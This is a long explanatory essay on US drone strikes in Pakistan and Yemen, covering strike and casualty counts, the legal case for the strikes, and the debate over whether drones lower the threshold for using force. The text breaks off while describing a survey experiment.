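# US drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen and the threshold for using force

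## What did the United States do in Pakistan and Yemen, and how many people did the strikes kill?

Between 2004 and 2018, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) fired missiles from drones at suspected militants in north-west Pakistan and killed at least 2,300 people. In Yemen, the CIA and the US military have killed at least 1,000 more since 2002, nearly all of them since December 2009, and the strikes there seem to be continuing. The United States was not at war with either country, and for years its officials would not discuss the strikes on the record. Because the drones put no American pilots in danger, the two campaigns became the main example in an argument over whether such weapons make governments more willing to use force.

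A drone is an aircraft with no one on board; a remote crew flies it and decides when to fire. Both campaigns began as targeted killing, a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody.

Lawyers and philosophers judge such killing by two sets of rules. *Jus ad bellum* covers when a state may resort to force. It requires a just cause (usually defence against an attack), a decision by a legitimate authority, proportionality (the expected harm of resorting to force must not outweigh the good it aims at) and last resort (no reasonable alternative remains). *Jus in bello* covers how a state may fight once war has begun, above all whom it may attack and how much harm to civilians it may accept. A strike can satisfy one set and break the other. For example, a state may have had no right to use force even if its missile killed only one militant.

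The "threshold for using force" can mean three things. The legal threshold is the point at which the law permits force, for instance after an armed attack. The moral threshold is the point at which force becomes justified. The political threshold is how much threat, or how large an expected gain, it takes before leaders choose force. A new weapon could lower the political threshold without changing the legal one.

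### Pakistan, 2004 to 2018

The Pakistani campaign began on 17 June 2004, when a Hellfire missile killed the Taliban commander Nek Muhammad, according to Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations. Common Dreams (2014) reports that Mark Mazzetti of the *New York Times* uncovered a deal in which the CIA would kill Muhammad, whom Pakistan wanted dead but who posed no threat to the United States, and Pakistan would open its airspace for strikes on al-Qaeda in return.

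The United States carried out few drone strikes in Pakistan before 2008. The chart in ProPublica's *How Obama Drone Death Claims Stack Up* shows nine from 2004 to 2007, then 33 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 118 in 2010, the peak year. Later counts for 2010 are slightly higher. *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018), from the Washington think tank New America, lists 122 strikes, and the timeline in *Pakistan*, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, lists 128.

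From 2008 the CIA also carried out signature strikes, which target unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. A news report that World Can't Wait (2011) reposted gives New America's figures at the time. Strikes rose from 33 in 2008 to 118 in 2010, while the number of "militant leaders" killed rose only from 10 to 12. That is about one leader for every three strikes in 2008 and one for every ten in 2010. The targets had plainly changed, though not all the other strikes were signature strikes, since some missiles missed and the CIA knew some lower-ranking fighters by name. A defender of the wider targeting argued in the same report that a force attacking only enemy commanders is likely to be overrun by their troops.

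New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) lists 48 US strikes in Pakistan under George W. Bush, 353 under Barack Obama and 13 under Donald Trump. The CIA ran nearly all of them. The military carried out one, on 21 May 2016, which killed the Afghan Taliban's leader, Mullah Akhtar Mansour. Obama discussed that strike openly. No strikes followed for nine months, until Trump resumed them in March 2017. The last recorded strike was in July 2018.

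### Yemen, 2002 to 2026

On 3 November 2002, a CIA drone hit a car in the desert of Yemen's Marib province. According to *America's Endless Counterterrorism War in Yemen* (Sterman, 2022), the strike killed six people, including Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, who US officials believed had planned the 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, and Kamal Derwish, an American citizen. The strike caused a backlash, and the Bush administration went back to working through the Yemeni government and is not known to have struck Yemen again.

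Early in 2009 militants from Yemen and Saudi Arabia merged to form al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP). According to Common Dreams (2012), the CIA was busy elsewhere, so the job of crushing the group went to Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the military's special forces headquarters. On 17 December 2009 JSOC fired at least one cruise missile loaded with cluster bombs at a gathering near the village of al-Majala. A Yemeni parliamentary commission found that the strike killed 14 alleged militants and 44 civilians. Eight days later a Nigerian trained by AQAP tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but his bomb failed.

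The campaign in Yemen resumed without drones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Yemen strikes visualised* (2012) shows nine years between the first drone strike and the next, during which the United States used cruise missiles and other weapons. In 2010 one of those missiles killed the deputy governor of Marib. His tribe then turned against the government, and Yemen asked for a halt to the strikes. Drones returned in 2011, when the CIA joined the campaign. That September a drone strike killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American who had become one of AQAP's plotters. From then on the CIA and the military ran parallel campaigns. New America counts 56 strikes in 2012, the most in any year of Obama's presidency.

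In 2013 the White House tightened the rules for strikes outside recognised war zones, requiring near certainty about the target's identity and near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. In early 2017 the Trump administration declared three Yemeni provinces "areas of active hostilities", which let commanders there order strikes without the long process of executive approval. *Eroding Transparency* (2020), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, lists 133 actions that US Central Command declared for 2017: 131 air strikes and two ground raids. The Bureau had confirmed 150 US strikes across the Bush and Obama presidencies. The number fell to 36 in 2018, and by 2020 to levels last seen a decade earlier.

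The United States has confirmed no strike on AQAP since 2020, but Yemeni media and analysts reported several during 2025 and into 2026, according to Sterman's *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (2026). DeCamp's *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention* (April 2026) cites a count by the Yemen Data Project, which collects data on air raids in the country. Using open sources, the project found 21 reported US drone strikes between January 2025 and March 2026, and eight in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency. These are separate from the spring 2025 air campaign against the Houthis, the movement that holds the capital. The evidence for any single strike can be thin. In the latest case, Xinhua's *Suspected U.S. drone strike kills alleged al-Qaeda member in SE Yemen* (2026) reports that a vehicle was hit in Hadramout province on 22 September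 2026, killing one man and wounding another. Its source was one anonymous local official who did not know who the two men were. Other countries have also bombed Yemen in these years. A covert US campaign is likely, but these reports aren't enough to determine its exact size.

### The legal case for the strikes

A state may not normally use force on another state's territory, but it may do so with that state's consent or in self-defence. The United States relied on both exceptions in Pakistan and Yemen.

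A strike doesn't violate a country's sovereignty if its government has genuinely consented to it. Pakistan consented in secret but protested in public, and by 2012 its parliament was demanding an end to the strikes. It is unclear how much consent counts when the government that gave it denies it. Stanford and NYU's *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 study by two law school clinics, therefore begins its legal analysis with the question of whether the strikes violated Pakistan's sovereignty. Yemen's president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, was more open about his consent. The human rights organisation Alkarama (2016) objected that he had put large regions of the country at the disposal of the United States against the wishes of the population, while several armed movements contested his government's authority. Even genuine consent can't authorise a foreign state to kill people whom the consenting government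 could not lawfully kill itself.

The claim of self-defence rests on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". For al-Qaeda itself, that attack was 11 September 2001. For AQAP, defenders of the strikes point to the airliner plots. The law professor Robert Chesney argued in *Yemen Is a Hot Battlefield* that repeated attempts to bomb planes bound for the United States entitled the president to use at least some defensive force, much as Bill Clinton had fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda in 1998. Chesney was writing about the president's powers under the US constitution, but the Charter claim depends on the same facts, which support it fairly well for 2009 to 2012. Sterman, a critic of the war, accepts that AQAP nearly killed hundreds of people in 2009 and followed up with two more aviation plots.

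That reasoning covers people who plot against airliners, but it does much less to justify killing men who were fighting the Yemeni army. After a weekend of heavy strikes in April 2014, Just Security's *Ongoing “Drone Strikes” in Yemen Raise Four Questions* asked whether the United States had slid into fighting a domestic insurgency on the government's side. The answer affects whom the United States may target. In an armed conflict, a state may kill people because they are enemy fighters. Outside one, according to *Living Under Drones*, only human rights law applies, and it allows killing only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life.

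This is why the word "imminent" mattered so much. Under a Justice Department white paper that leaked in 2013, a senior figure posed an imminent threat, roughly, if he was continually involved in planning attacks and had not given it up, even without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. This is sensible in that terrorists plan in secret, and a government that waits for the last moment may well miss it. But a reading this broad can cover almost any member of a hostile group. Letta Tayler of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams in 2014 that it was "hard to believe" that the hundreds of Yemenis killed had all posed an imminent threat to Americans. A strike on New Year's Day 2019 is an awkward case for the doctrine because it seems more like punishment than defence. It killed Jamal al-Badawi for his part in the *Cole* bombing of 2000, and in *US Military’s Ambiguous Definition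 of a ‘Legitimate’ Target*, Johnsen quotes a military statement that called him a "legacy" operative.

### Counting the dead

Nobody has a full list of the people killed. The US government would not provide one, so independent trackers worked mostly from news reports, according to a Columbia Law School study of their methods. The two most useful counts come from the Bureau, which collected data from 2010 to 2020, and from New America. The Bureau's closing totals are preserved in Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan* and *Strikes in Yemen*. New America's civilian count for Pakistan appears in the encyclopedia article *American drone strikes in Pakistan*, and its Yemen totals appear in *United States intervention in Yemen*, from the same encyclopedia.

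| | Bureau | New America |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: strikes | 430 | 414 |
| Pakistan: people killed | 2,515–4,026 | 2,366–3,702 |
| Pakistan: civilians among them | 424–969 | 245–303 |
| Pakistan: civilian share | 17–24% | 8–10% |
| Yemen: people killed | 1,020–1,384 | 1,367–1,758 |
| Yemen: civilians among them | 174–225 | 116–149 |
| Yemen: civilian share | 16–17% | about 8.5% |

The civilian shares come from dividing the low civilian count by the low total and the high civilian count by the high total, which makes them look more certain than they are. Dividing the Bureau's low civilian count for Pakistan by its high total, and its high civilian count by its low total, gives a range of 11% to 39%.

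The Pakistan and Yemen rows also measure different things. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology*, the Pakistan data cover drone strikes only, while the Yemen data (329 strikes) take in other air strikes, missile attacks and ground operations. New America's Yemen list is mixed as well. The difference is not small. The 44 civilians of al-Majala, whom a cruise missile killed, equal a quarter of the Bureau's minimum for Yemen. For 2017 to 2020, Airwars attributes at least 40% of the civilian deaths to ground raids, which made up no more than 3% of US actions. Anyone who quotes the Yemen totals as the toll of drones is overstating it. (A newer and much higher Airwars tally for Yemen, 443 to 642 civilians in Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen*, is no help here, because it includes the strikes on the Houthis.)

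For Pakistan, the two trackers report nearly the same numbers of strikes and deaths but differ on who was killed.

Part of the reason is that they used different sources. Chris Woods, who led the Bureau's project, complained to the news agency Inter Press Service (*Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012*, 2012) that New America relied on a few media reports from just after each strike. An Associated Press investigation with 80 eyewitnesses had found previously unknown civilian deaths in a fifth of the strikes it sampled, and New America had not added them. Woods was criticising a rival, but the Bureau did revise its entries months or years later, and it sent researchers into the field three times.

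Later work in Yemen supports Woods's point. New America found specific reports of only 48 US operations there in 2017, although Central Command had declared well over a hundred. Airwars, which also searched Arabic-language local media and social media, put civilian deaths during Trump's first term at 86 to 154, compared with New America's 27 to 48. For example, Central Command reported that a strike on 23 November 2017 killed two Islamic State militants, but local outlets identified the dead as a 25-year-old man and a 14-year-old boy on a motorbike, and said they were civilians.

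Coding rules matter at least as much. When only one source reports civilian deaths, or sources conflict, the Bureau records a range from zero to the highest number reported. It does the same when the dead are described only as "people" or "local tribesmen". Doubtful cases therefore raise its maximum but not its minimum, which is why its range for Pakistan is so wide.

The civilian death toll depends on the rule for deciding who was a civilian, as New America's own figures show. Ceasefire.ca's *The Year of the Drone* summarises New America's first study, from early 2010, which found that 114 strikes had killed 830 to 1,210 people, of whom 550 to 850 were militants. The study treated everyone else, about 32% of the dead, as civilians. That makes 280 to 360 civilians, yet New America's present figure for the whole campaign, which includes 300 more strikes, is 245 to 303. More accurate strikes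 after 2010 could have lowered the percentage but not the running total, so New America must have reclassified some of the people it first counted as civilians. Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign*, also based on press reports and published in 2010 within a few months of New America's study, counted only those whom reports clearly identified as civilians. It put them at 5% of the dead, with another 15% "unknown".

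The word "militant" has no accepted legal definition. The Bureau could name fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 dead in its records, and for most of the rest the label came from officials or from a guess about whose house or car the missile had hit. Some of the unnamed died when missiles missed their intended targets. Common Dreams (2016) cites a study by the legal charity Reprieve, which estimated that failed attempts to kill particular targets in Pakistan and Yemen killed up to 1,147 unknown people.

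The US government gave much lower figures. Unnamed officials once put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits". On 1 July 2016 the administration published its first official estimate, which was that 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants in all countries outside areas of active hostilities. The Bureau's range for the same years was 380 to 801, six or seven times as high. New America, the more cautious tracker, still counted at least twice as many civilian deaths as the government. Just Security (2016) put New America's total for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia at 216 to 254.

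The government had classified intelligence that no journalist could see, and some people whom the press called civilians may have been fighters. The government may also have counted differently. In May 2012, the *New York Times* reported that officials in effect treated every male of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later cleared him (*By The Numbers* reproduces the passage). The government denied doing this in its 2016 release. Outsiders could not check, because the release gave no places, dates or breakdown by country or year.

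The official period includes the al-Majala missile attack of December 2009. If the government accepted the Yemeni commission's finding that the attack killed 44 civilians, then that attack accounts for between 38% and 69% of all the civilian deaths the government admitted to in seven years, and the other 472 strikes killed between 20 and 72 civilians in total.

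## Why would drones make it easier to resort to force, and would that be wrong?

The argument that drones make governments too ready to use force has four premises:

1. Drones cut the costs of force to the side that uses them.
2. Those costs hold leaders back.
3. So leaders who have drones use force more often.
4. The extra uses of force are, on balance, wrong.

If all four premises are true, drones do harm in this respect however accurate each strike is. The third follows from the first two only if no other cost rises to offset those that fell. "Costs" covers three different things: deaths among one's own forces, trouble with foreign governments, and legal trouble at home.

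### Fewer deaths among one's own forces

A drone's crew may sit thousands of miles from the target, so none of them dies if someone shoots it down. One objection is that low-risk force is not new. Cruise missiles also put no pilot in danger, and Leveringhaus recalls Michael Ignatieff's description of the 1999 Kosovo war, in which NATO did most of the fighting but most of those who died were Serbs.

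Unlike a cruise missile, a drone can wait for its target. In *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition*, Brunstetter and Braun (2011) point out that a drone can stay up for days, needs little support on the ground and can track a single suspect. Without drones, hunting one man in a remote valley would often mean sending soldiers. Drones therefore often spare US forces the risk of a raid, which is much larger than the risk of a bombing run.

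In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2017) questions whether drones reduce a country's own casualties once civilians are counted, since militants who can't reach its soldiers may attack its cities instead. He acknowledges that he has no evidence that this has happened. Even if it had, force could still have become easier for leaders to choose, because they respond to the deaths they expect voters to blame on them. As Di Nucci notes, a terrorist attack is less obviously connected to a government's policy than soldiers' deaths are to a war.

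Many defenders of drones think the fear of losing soldiers deters leaders from using force. Their standard example is the Clinton administration's decision to stay out of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), which Schleusener reviews in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes the effect of removing that fear as moral hazard. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks or do more harm when someone else bears the consequences.

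### Less trouble abroad

Di Nucci thinks philosophers have focused on the wrong reason why drones might make force more likely. Drones may both save soldiers and make force more likely, without the first causing the second. His evidence is a speech Barack Obama gave on 23 May 2013. On Di Nucci's reading, Obama defended drones on the grounds that other countries found them more acceptable than the alternatives, which would make Americans look like "occupying armies", and did not appeal to the safety of US troops.

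The speech, *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy* (2013), supports only part of this. Obama objected to three alternatives to drones, for different reasons. He said conventional air power and missiles were less precise, so they would probably kill more civilians and cause more outrage. Special forces raids could start firefights with local tribes, set off an international crisis and pose "profound risks to our troops". His remark about occupying armies referred to the third alternative, invasion. He also said that putting boots on the ground would mean "more U.S. deaths, more Black Hawks down". Di Nucci is wrong to leave out the safety of American troops, which was plainly one of Obama's reasons.

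Still, the speech contains better evidence for Di Nucci's argument than the line he quotes. In May 2011 US special forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without losing anyone. Obama said the backlash there was so severe that the United States was only beginning to rebuild the relationship two years later. So a raid can seriously damage relations with another country even when every soldier comes home. It is harder to tell whether foreign governments object less to drones than to crewed aircraft. Di Nucci cites some signs from Pakistan and Libya that they do, but warns that the people who welcomed the drones were not the people under attack.

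Secrecy also makes force politically easier to use. Di Nucci notes that the media find drone operations harder to report on. Obama, who oversaw most of the strikes in Pakistan, conceded that the precision and secrecy of drone strikes could shield the government "from the public scrutiny that a troop deployment invites", and could lead a president to see them as "a cure-all for terrorism". That comes close to granting the second and third premises. He did not say that he had given in to this temptation, but he gave it as his reason for insisting on oversight, including briefings to congressional committees on every strike.

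### Less trouble with the law at home

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw US forces from "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation, but it doesn't define the term.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval ran out during the Libyan intervention of 2011. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not count as hostilities. His testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), relied on four factors taken together: the mission was limited, US forces were barely exposed, escalation was unlikely and the military means were modest. By then the United States was mostly supplying intelligence and refuelling, and its own strikes were limited to air defences and a few Predator drone targets. Koh said the conclusion might have been different if any one of the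 four factors had been absent, and that he was not proposing a theory under which the deaths of foreigners don't matter.

In 2025 the Trump administration made a much blunter version of the argument when US forces were killing people on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it said were carrying drugs. Lyngaas reports in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes* that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official told the Washington Examiner, in *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*, that the law applied to putting American service members in harm's way, whereas these strikes came largely from drones and from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone. This reasoning rests almost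 entirely on one of Koh's four factors, the limited danger to US forces. On this reading, a president may keep killing people without Congress's approval as long as those people can't endanger US forces.

Critics have good replies. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, quotes the House committee report on the 1973 law, according to which Congress chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". Presidents have also reported low-risk attacks under the same law, such as the 1998 strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan. Koh had already argued that the House report gave no clear direction on what either term meant. That argument may be enough to defend the Libya campaign, but it doesn't help defend the boat strikes, because the administration also says it is in an armed conflict with the traffickers, and it is hard to see how an armed conflict could involve no hostilities.

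This may not lower the threshold much, because the law was a weak restraint to begin with. In *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, Ruhl (2026) argues that it works as little more than a reporting requirement, and points out that Donald Trump sent forces into Venezuela and bombed Iran in 2026 without authorisation. Koh testified that the Reagan administration denied there were hostilities in Lebanon even though attackers had killed four marines. Drones give presidents a better excuse for avoiding the law, but presidents have avoided it without that excuse. The excuse also doesn't explain the campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, for which Obama relied on the authorisation that Congress had passed in the week after 11 September 2001.

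### More strikes or smaller wars?

If drones make it easier to resort to force, leaders might use more force, or they might use drones in place of something worse. Obama claimed the second, arguing that raids would lead to mission creep and "could easily escalate into new wars".

Brunstetter and Braun think drones may put off a large war by giving leaders another way to deal with a threat, while also making small strikes so easy that they become a habit. There would then be more attacks but less violence overall. Lin-Greenberg predicts roughly the same thing, "more but milder conflicts".

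Defenders of drone strikes can say a strike reduced the use of force only if a larger operation would otherwise have gone ahead. If the alternative was to do nothing, the strike added force, however limited it was.

### Would the extra force be wrong?

The writer Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu accept that drones lower the threshold for using force, and say this could be good. In a passage of *Robot Guardians* (2013) that Di Nucci quotes, they argue that drones could "as easily" enable just wars as unjust ones. Fear of casualties kept the United States out of Rwanda. In Kosovo, it made NATO cautious, which left the alliance less able to stop atrocities and increased the harm it did to civilians. Removing the danger to intervening forces should therefore lead to more humanitarian interventions and better ones. Statman (2014) also expects drones to make states more willing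 to join such interventions.

Di Nucci replies that we should judge drones by their net effect, which includes the few good interventions and all the other wars that leaders would not have fought without them. Counting just and unjust wars isn't enough either, because much of the violence that drones make possible is targeted killing, which often doesn't count as war.

This reply seems right, but fear of casualties stops both good and bad operations, and the reply leaves open whether that fear does more good than harm. There is some reason to think that the operations it stops are worse than average. If leaders go after the most valuable targets first, the strikes they order only because drones reduce the risk to their own troops will tend to be the ones with the least to gain. The surge of strikes in Pakistan after 2008, which killed few extra leaders, fits that pattern. On the other hand,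 governments rank operations by national interest, and rescuing foreigners ranks low, so a humanitarian intervention may be the kind of operation a state undertakes only when the risk to its own troops is small.

The Libyan intervention offers evidence for both sides. Koh said that it had prevented an imminent massacre in Benghazi with no US casualties and no ground troops, which is close to what Beauchamp and Savulescu hope for. However, allied aircraft flew the great majority of the strike missions, so little of that result can be credited to drones. Low risk also made the operation easier to start, but it still grew from protecting civilians into overthrowing the government.

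### What counts as a last resort when force is cheap?

There is always something else to try before using force, so whether force is a last resort depends on which alternatives are reasonable. Brunstetter and Braun fear that drones will lead officials to see strikes as a way of avoiding war, and therefore as exempt from the last-resort requirement. Officials would then stop considering arrest or continued surveillance, and killing would become the default.

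An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The United States suspects a man in a remote district of planning an attack that would kill 50 Americans. It has four options.

| Option | Chance of stopping him | Expected soldiers killed | Expected bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask local police to capture him | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and keep watching | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Send a raid | 80% | 2 | 3 |
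| Fire from a drone | 80% | 0 | 1 |

The local police are unlikely to succeed, so the choice is between waiting and force. Force is 30 percentage points more likely than waiting to stop him. If *p* is the probability that he would carry out the attack if left alone, choosing force over waiting saves 0.3 × 50 × *p* lives on average, or 15*p*. The raid costs five lives, so it beats waiting only if *p* is above 33%. The drone strike costs one, so it beats waiting once *p* is above about 7%. (The sum leaves out the suspect's own life.)

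Now suppose that *p* is 15%. Waiting was reasonable before drones existed, but with a drone overhead it looks like a needless risk, even though nothing about the man, the evidence or the police has changed.

This shift is partly legitimate because fewer soldiers and bystanders die, and it would be strange for a moral rule to ignore their lives. But the result depends on whose deaths the leader counts. The moral hazard is clearest when a leader cares only about American lives. That leader would order the raid when *p* is above 13%, but the drone strike at any probability above zero, because the one bystander it is expected to kill is a foreigner.

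The drone also makes waiting safer, because it can follow the man and fire later if he sets out to attack. If better surveillance raises the chance of stopping him by waiting from 50% to 70%, an immediate strike is better only when *p* is above 20%, so at 15% the right choice is again to wait. A government that took last resort seriously could therefore treat its drones as a reason to wait. It would also consider that capturing a man in a raid leaves a chance to correct the mistake if he is the wrong one, while killing him with a missile does not.

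### Rules for force short of war

The philosopher Michael Walzer suggested in 2006 that limited uses of force, such as single air strikes and no-fly zones, need rules of their own, which he called *jus ad vim* (the just use of force). *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim*, by Brunstetter and Braun, develops these rules, which are in some ways looser than those for war. They allow a state to respond with limited force to wrongs that would not justify a war, such as an embassy bombing or the kidnapping of its citizens. Force must still be a last resort, but this requires only an imminent threat, some attempt at non-violent measures, and conditions that rule out police action.

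In other ways the rules are stricter. A state using limited force has less excuse for killing civilians than a state at war, because it is responding to a smaller wrong. Brunstetter and Braun also add a new test, the probability of escalation. If a strike is likely to lead to war, the state must meet the full standard for going to war. In *Regulating the Use of Armed Drones in the Context of Force*, Lefante (2023) proposes writing *jus ad vim* into an international agreement on drones.

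In the example above, these rules would forbid the strike as long as the man could still be arrested or was not yet ready to act. They would therefore restrain the use of force if officials read "imminent" narrowly, which the Obama administration did not.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose objection Brunstetter and Braun discuss, thinks it is a mistake to adopt more permissive rules for small attacks because they will encourage unnecessary ones. He thinks any political violence, large or small, should require genuine reluctance. Koch adds, in *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold*, that such a right in practice benefits technologically capable states and may feed permanent low-level conflict.

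Brunstetter and Braun answer that governments already use limited force and that *jus ad bellum*, designed for large wars, gives little guidance about it. That is a fair point, but their escalation test is weak where drones are most useful. They judged that the strikes in Pakistan and Yemen carried little risk of war with either country. A government could therefore have passed the test before each of several hundred strikes without having to justify the campaign as a whole.

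## Did drones lead the United States to use more force than it otherwise would have?

Drones probably led the United States to use more force in Pakistan and Yemen, though it is hard to say how much more. The answer depends on what the United States would have done without armed drones. It might have sent crewed aircraft, fired cruise missiles, ordered raids, left the job to local forces or done nothing. If it would have bombed the same people from crewed aircraft, drones did not increase the amount of force it used.

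### What the alternatives were

The legal scholar Joshua Andresen argues in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* (2016) that the United States used drones where it could have used no other weapon. He thinks the government would not have fired cruise missiles at most of these targets, so he rejects as a false comparison the common defense that drones kill fewer civilians than cruise missiles would.

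A typical Tomahawk cruise missile has a 1,000-pound warhead and a blast radius of several hundred feet, and can hit only a stationary target. A drone's Hellfire missile has a 20-pound warhead and a blast radius of about 50 feet, and can hit a moving car. Andresen argues that firing a Tomahawk into a populated area would almost certainly be illegal, and politically unacceptable even if legal. Raids are hard to keep secret because things go wrong, as when a helicopter crashed during the bin Laden raid. Andresen cannot imagine the government having covertly carried out hundreds of raids or cruise missile attacks.

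Andresen overstates the case against cruise missiles. JSOC used at least one at al-Majala in 2009, so the government was plainly willing to do what he thinks it would have ruled out. But he seems right about the numbers. The campaign JSOC fought in Yemen without drones stayed small, and Yemen's government soon asked for a halt.

Crewed aircraft are a harder problem for Andresen, who concedes that they would be "a real alternative". The Predator and Reaper, the two drones the United States used for these strikes, are slow propeller planes that survive only where nobody can shoot them down, so crewed aircraft could have flown there too. Andresen responds by comparing civilian deaths. Estimates for drones in Pakistan range from one civilian killed for every four fighters to one for every 25, and those for NATO's crewed aircraft in Kosovo range from one for every two to one for every 25. These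 figures are too imprecise to show which was more humane, and they don't show whether the United States would have sent pilots over Pakistan.

The United States might have sent piloted aircraft less often than it sent drones, because a pilot can be captured. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and imprisoned its pilot, Gary Powers, which led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. In MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), Erik Lin-Greenberg says the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. Presidents do sometimes take this risk, as Eisenhower did when he sent pilots over the Soviet Union. But any government would be reluctant to send pilots to bomb an ally several hundred times over its official protests.

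The UK Ministry of Defence came to a similar conclusion in a 2011 doctrine note, *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems*. It stated that the United States was using only drones over Pakistan and Yemen although it had very capable crewed aircraft available, and wrote that without drones "it is unlikely a similar scale of force would be used". This is a notable admission from a close ally, but it is weak evidence because the note offered no inside information about American decisions and was wrong about Yemen, where the strikes of 2009 and 2010 had come from cruise missiles and other weapons. Such notes also get less rigorous scrutiny than formal doctrine, according to *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, Shields's review in the Royal Air Force's journal. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2011 note.

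The other alternative was to rely on local forces, as the Bush administration had preferred to do in Yemen. That would have reduced American force but not necessarily total force, because Yemeni and Pakistani soldiers would have done some of the killing.

The United States would surely have attacked a few of the targets without drones. It had fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda in 1998, before it had armed drones, and it would have gone after bin Laden or the men behind the airliner plots with whatever weapons it had. It is much less likely that it would have sent pilots or commandos after the hundreds of lower-ranking fighters who died in Pakistan after 2008.

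### Why strikes rose and fell

The United States often had drones and didn't use them, which is some evidence against the idea that drones made using force easy. It refrained from strikes in Yemen for seven years after 2002, and the recorded strikes in Pakistan ended in 2018, although the United States still has drones.

Backlash over the 2002 strike explains the long gap between strikes in Yemen better than fear of losing soldiers does. Armed drones were also new at the time, so there may have been few to spare. Later, presidents changed the rules for strikes, and the number of strikes changed with them. Other restraints still work when a country's own forces are not in danger.

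This doesn't refute the claim that drones increased the use of force. Their constant availability can't explain why strikes rose in one year and fell in another, but the whole campaign may still have depended on it. Testing that requires a period without drones, and Yemen comes close to providing one. From December 2009 until 2011, the United States attacked AQAP without drones, and Sterman counts only a small number of strikes in the opening months. After drones returned, strikes rose to their Obama-era peak in 2012.

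During the same period, AQAP seized territory in the turmoil after the Arab Spring, which gave the United States more targets and more reason to attack them. Strikes might have increased in 2011 and 2012 with any weapon, so the timing is consistent with the claim about drones but also with a response to a stronger enemy.

The 2025 campaign against the Houthis shows that the United States will bomb Yemen even when it is expensive. The operation began in March and had cost more than $1 billion by the end of April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen*. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the paper that Trump launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden had. Researchers from Brown University and the Yemeni group Mwatana counted 208 civilian deaths. Trump, frustrated with the lack of progress,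 stopped the operation on 5 May.

So the United States has been willing to use force in Yemen without cheap weapons. But the Houthis were attacking warships and merchant vessels, and leaders accept high costs when they think a lot is at stake. The argument about drones concerns smaller threats, where a modest cost might deter a leader. The Inquirer also doesn't say how many of the strikes came from crewed aircraft, so it is unclear how much danger American pilots faced.

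### Starting a campaign and keeping it going

Drones may have mattered less for starting the US war in Yemen than for keeping it going. Sterman accepts that the case for military action was reasonable in 2009, the year of the airliner plot. A president facing that threat had strong reasons to act with or without drones. By 2022, the United States still had not ended the war, although Sterman judged the threat to the American homeland to be much smaller. AQAP mostly tried to inspire attackers over the internet, and Yemen's civil war had made it very hard for recruits to travel there for training.

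Sterman calls this an "endless war", meaning one in which a country pursues objectives it can't achieve but is in no danger of being defeated or shut out of the battlefield. The United States repeatedly promised to destroy AQAP, which Sterman thinks is probably impossible. When it settled for less, such as "disrupting" the group, it rarely said what would count as success. Meanwhile AQAP struggled to hurt American forces, because the United States relied on drones and local partners.

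Drones therefore help to explain why the United States couldn't lose, but not its choice of unreachable goals. Sterman puts more of the blame on those goals and on the 2001 law authorising force, which keeps the state of war in place even when the strikes pause. Casualties don't reliably end a war either, since American troops fought in Afghanistan for twenty years and more than 2,000 of them died. But deaths do make people ask what a war is for. In Yemen, the pace of strikes rose and fell sharply without public explanation, and few Americans had a reason to demand one.

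### Would voters have objected?

If leaders avoid using force because voters hate losing soldiers, voters should be more supportive of an attack when drones carry it out. Walsh and Schulzke tested this in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) with more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each read an invented news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The stories varied the type of force (drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops) and the aim (fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, or saving a government from overthrow). About 300 people read each of the 12 versions.

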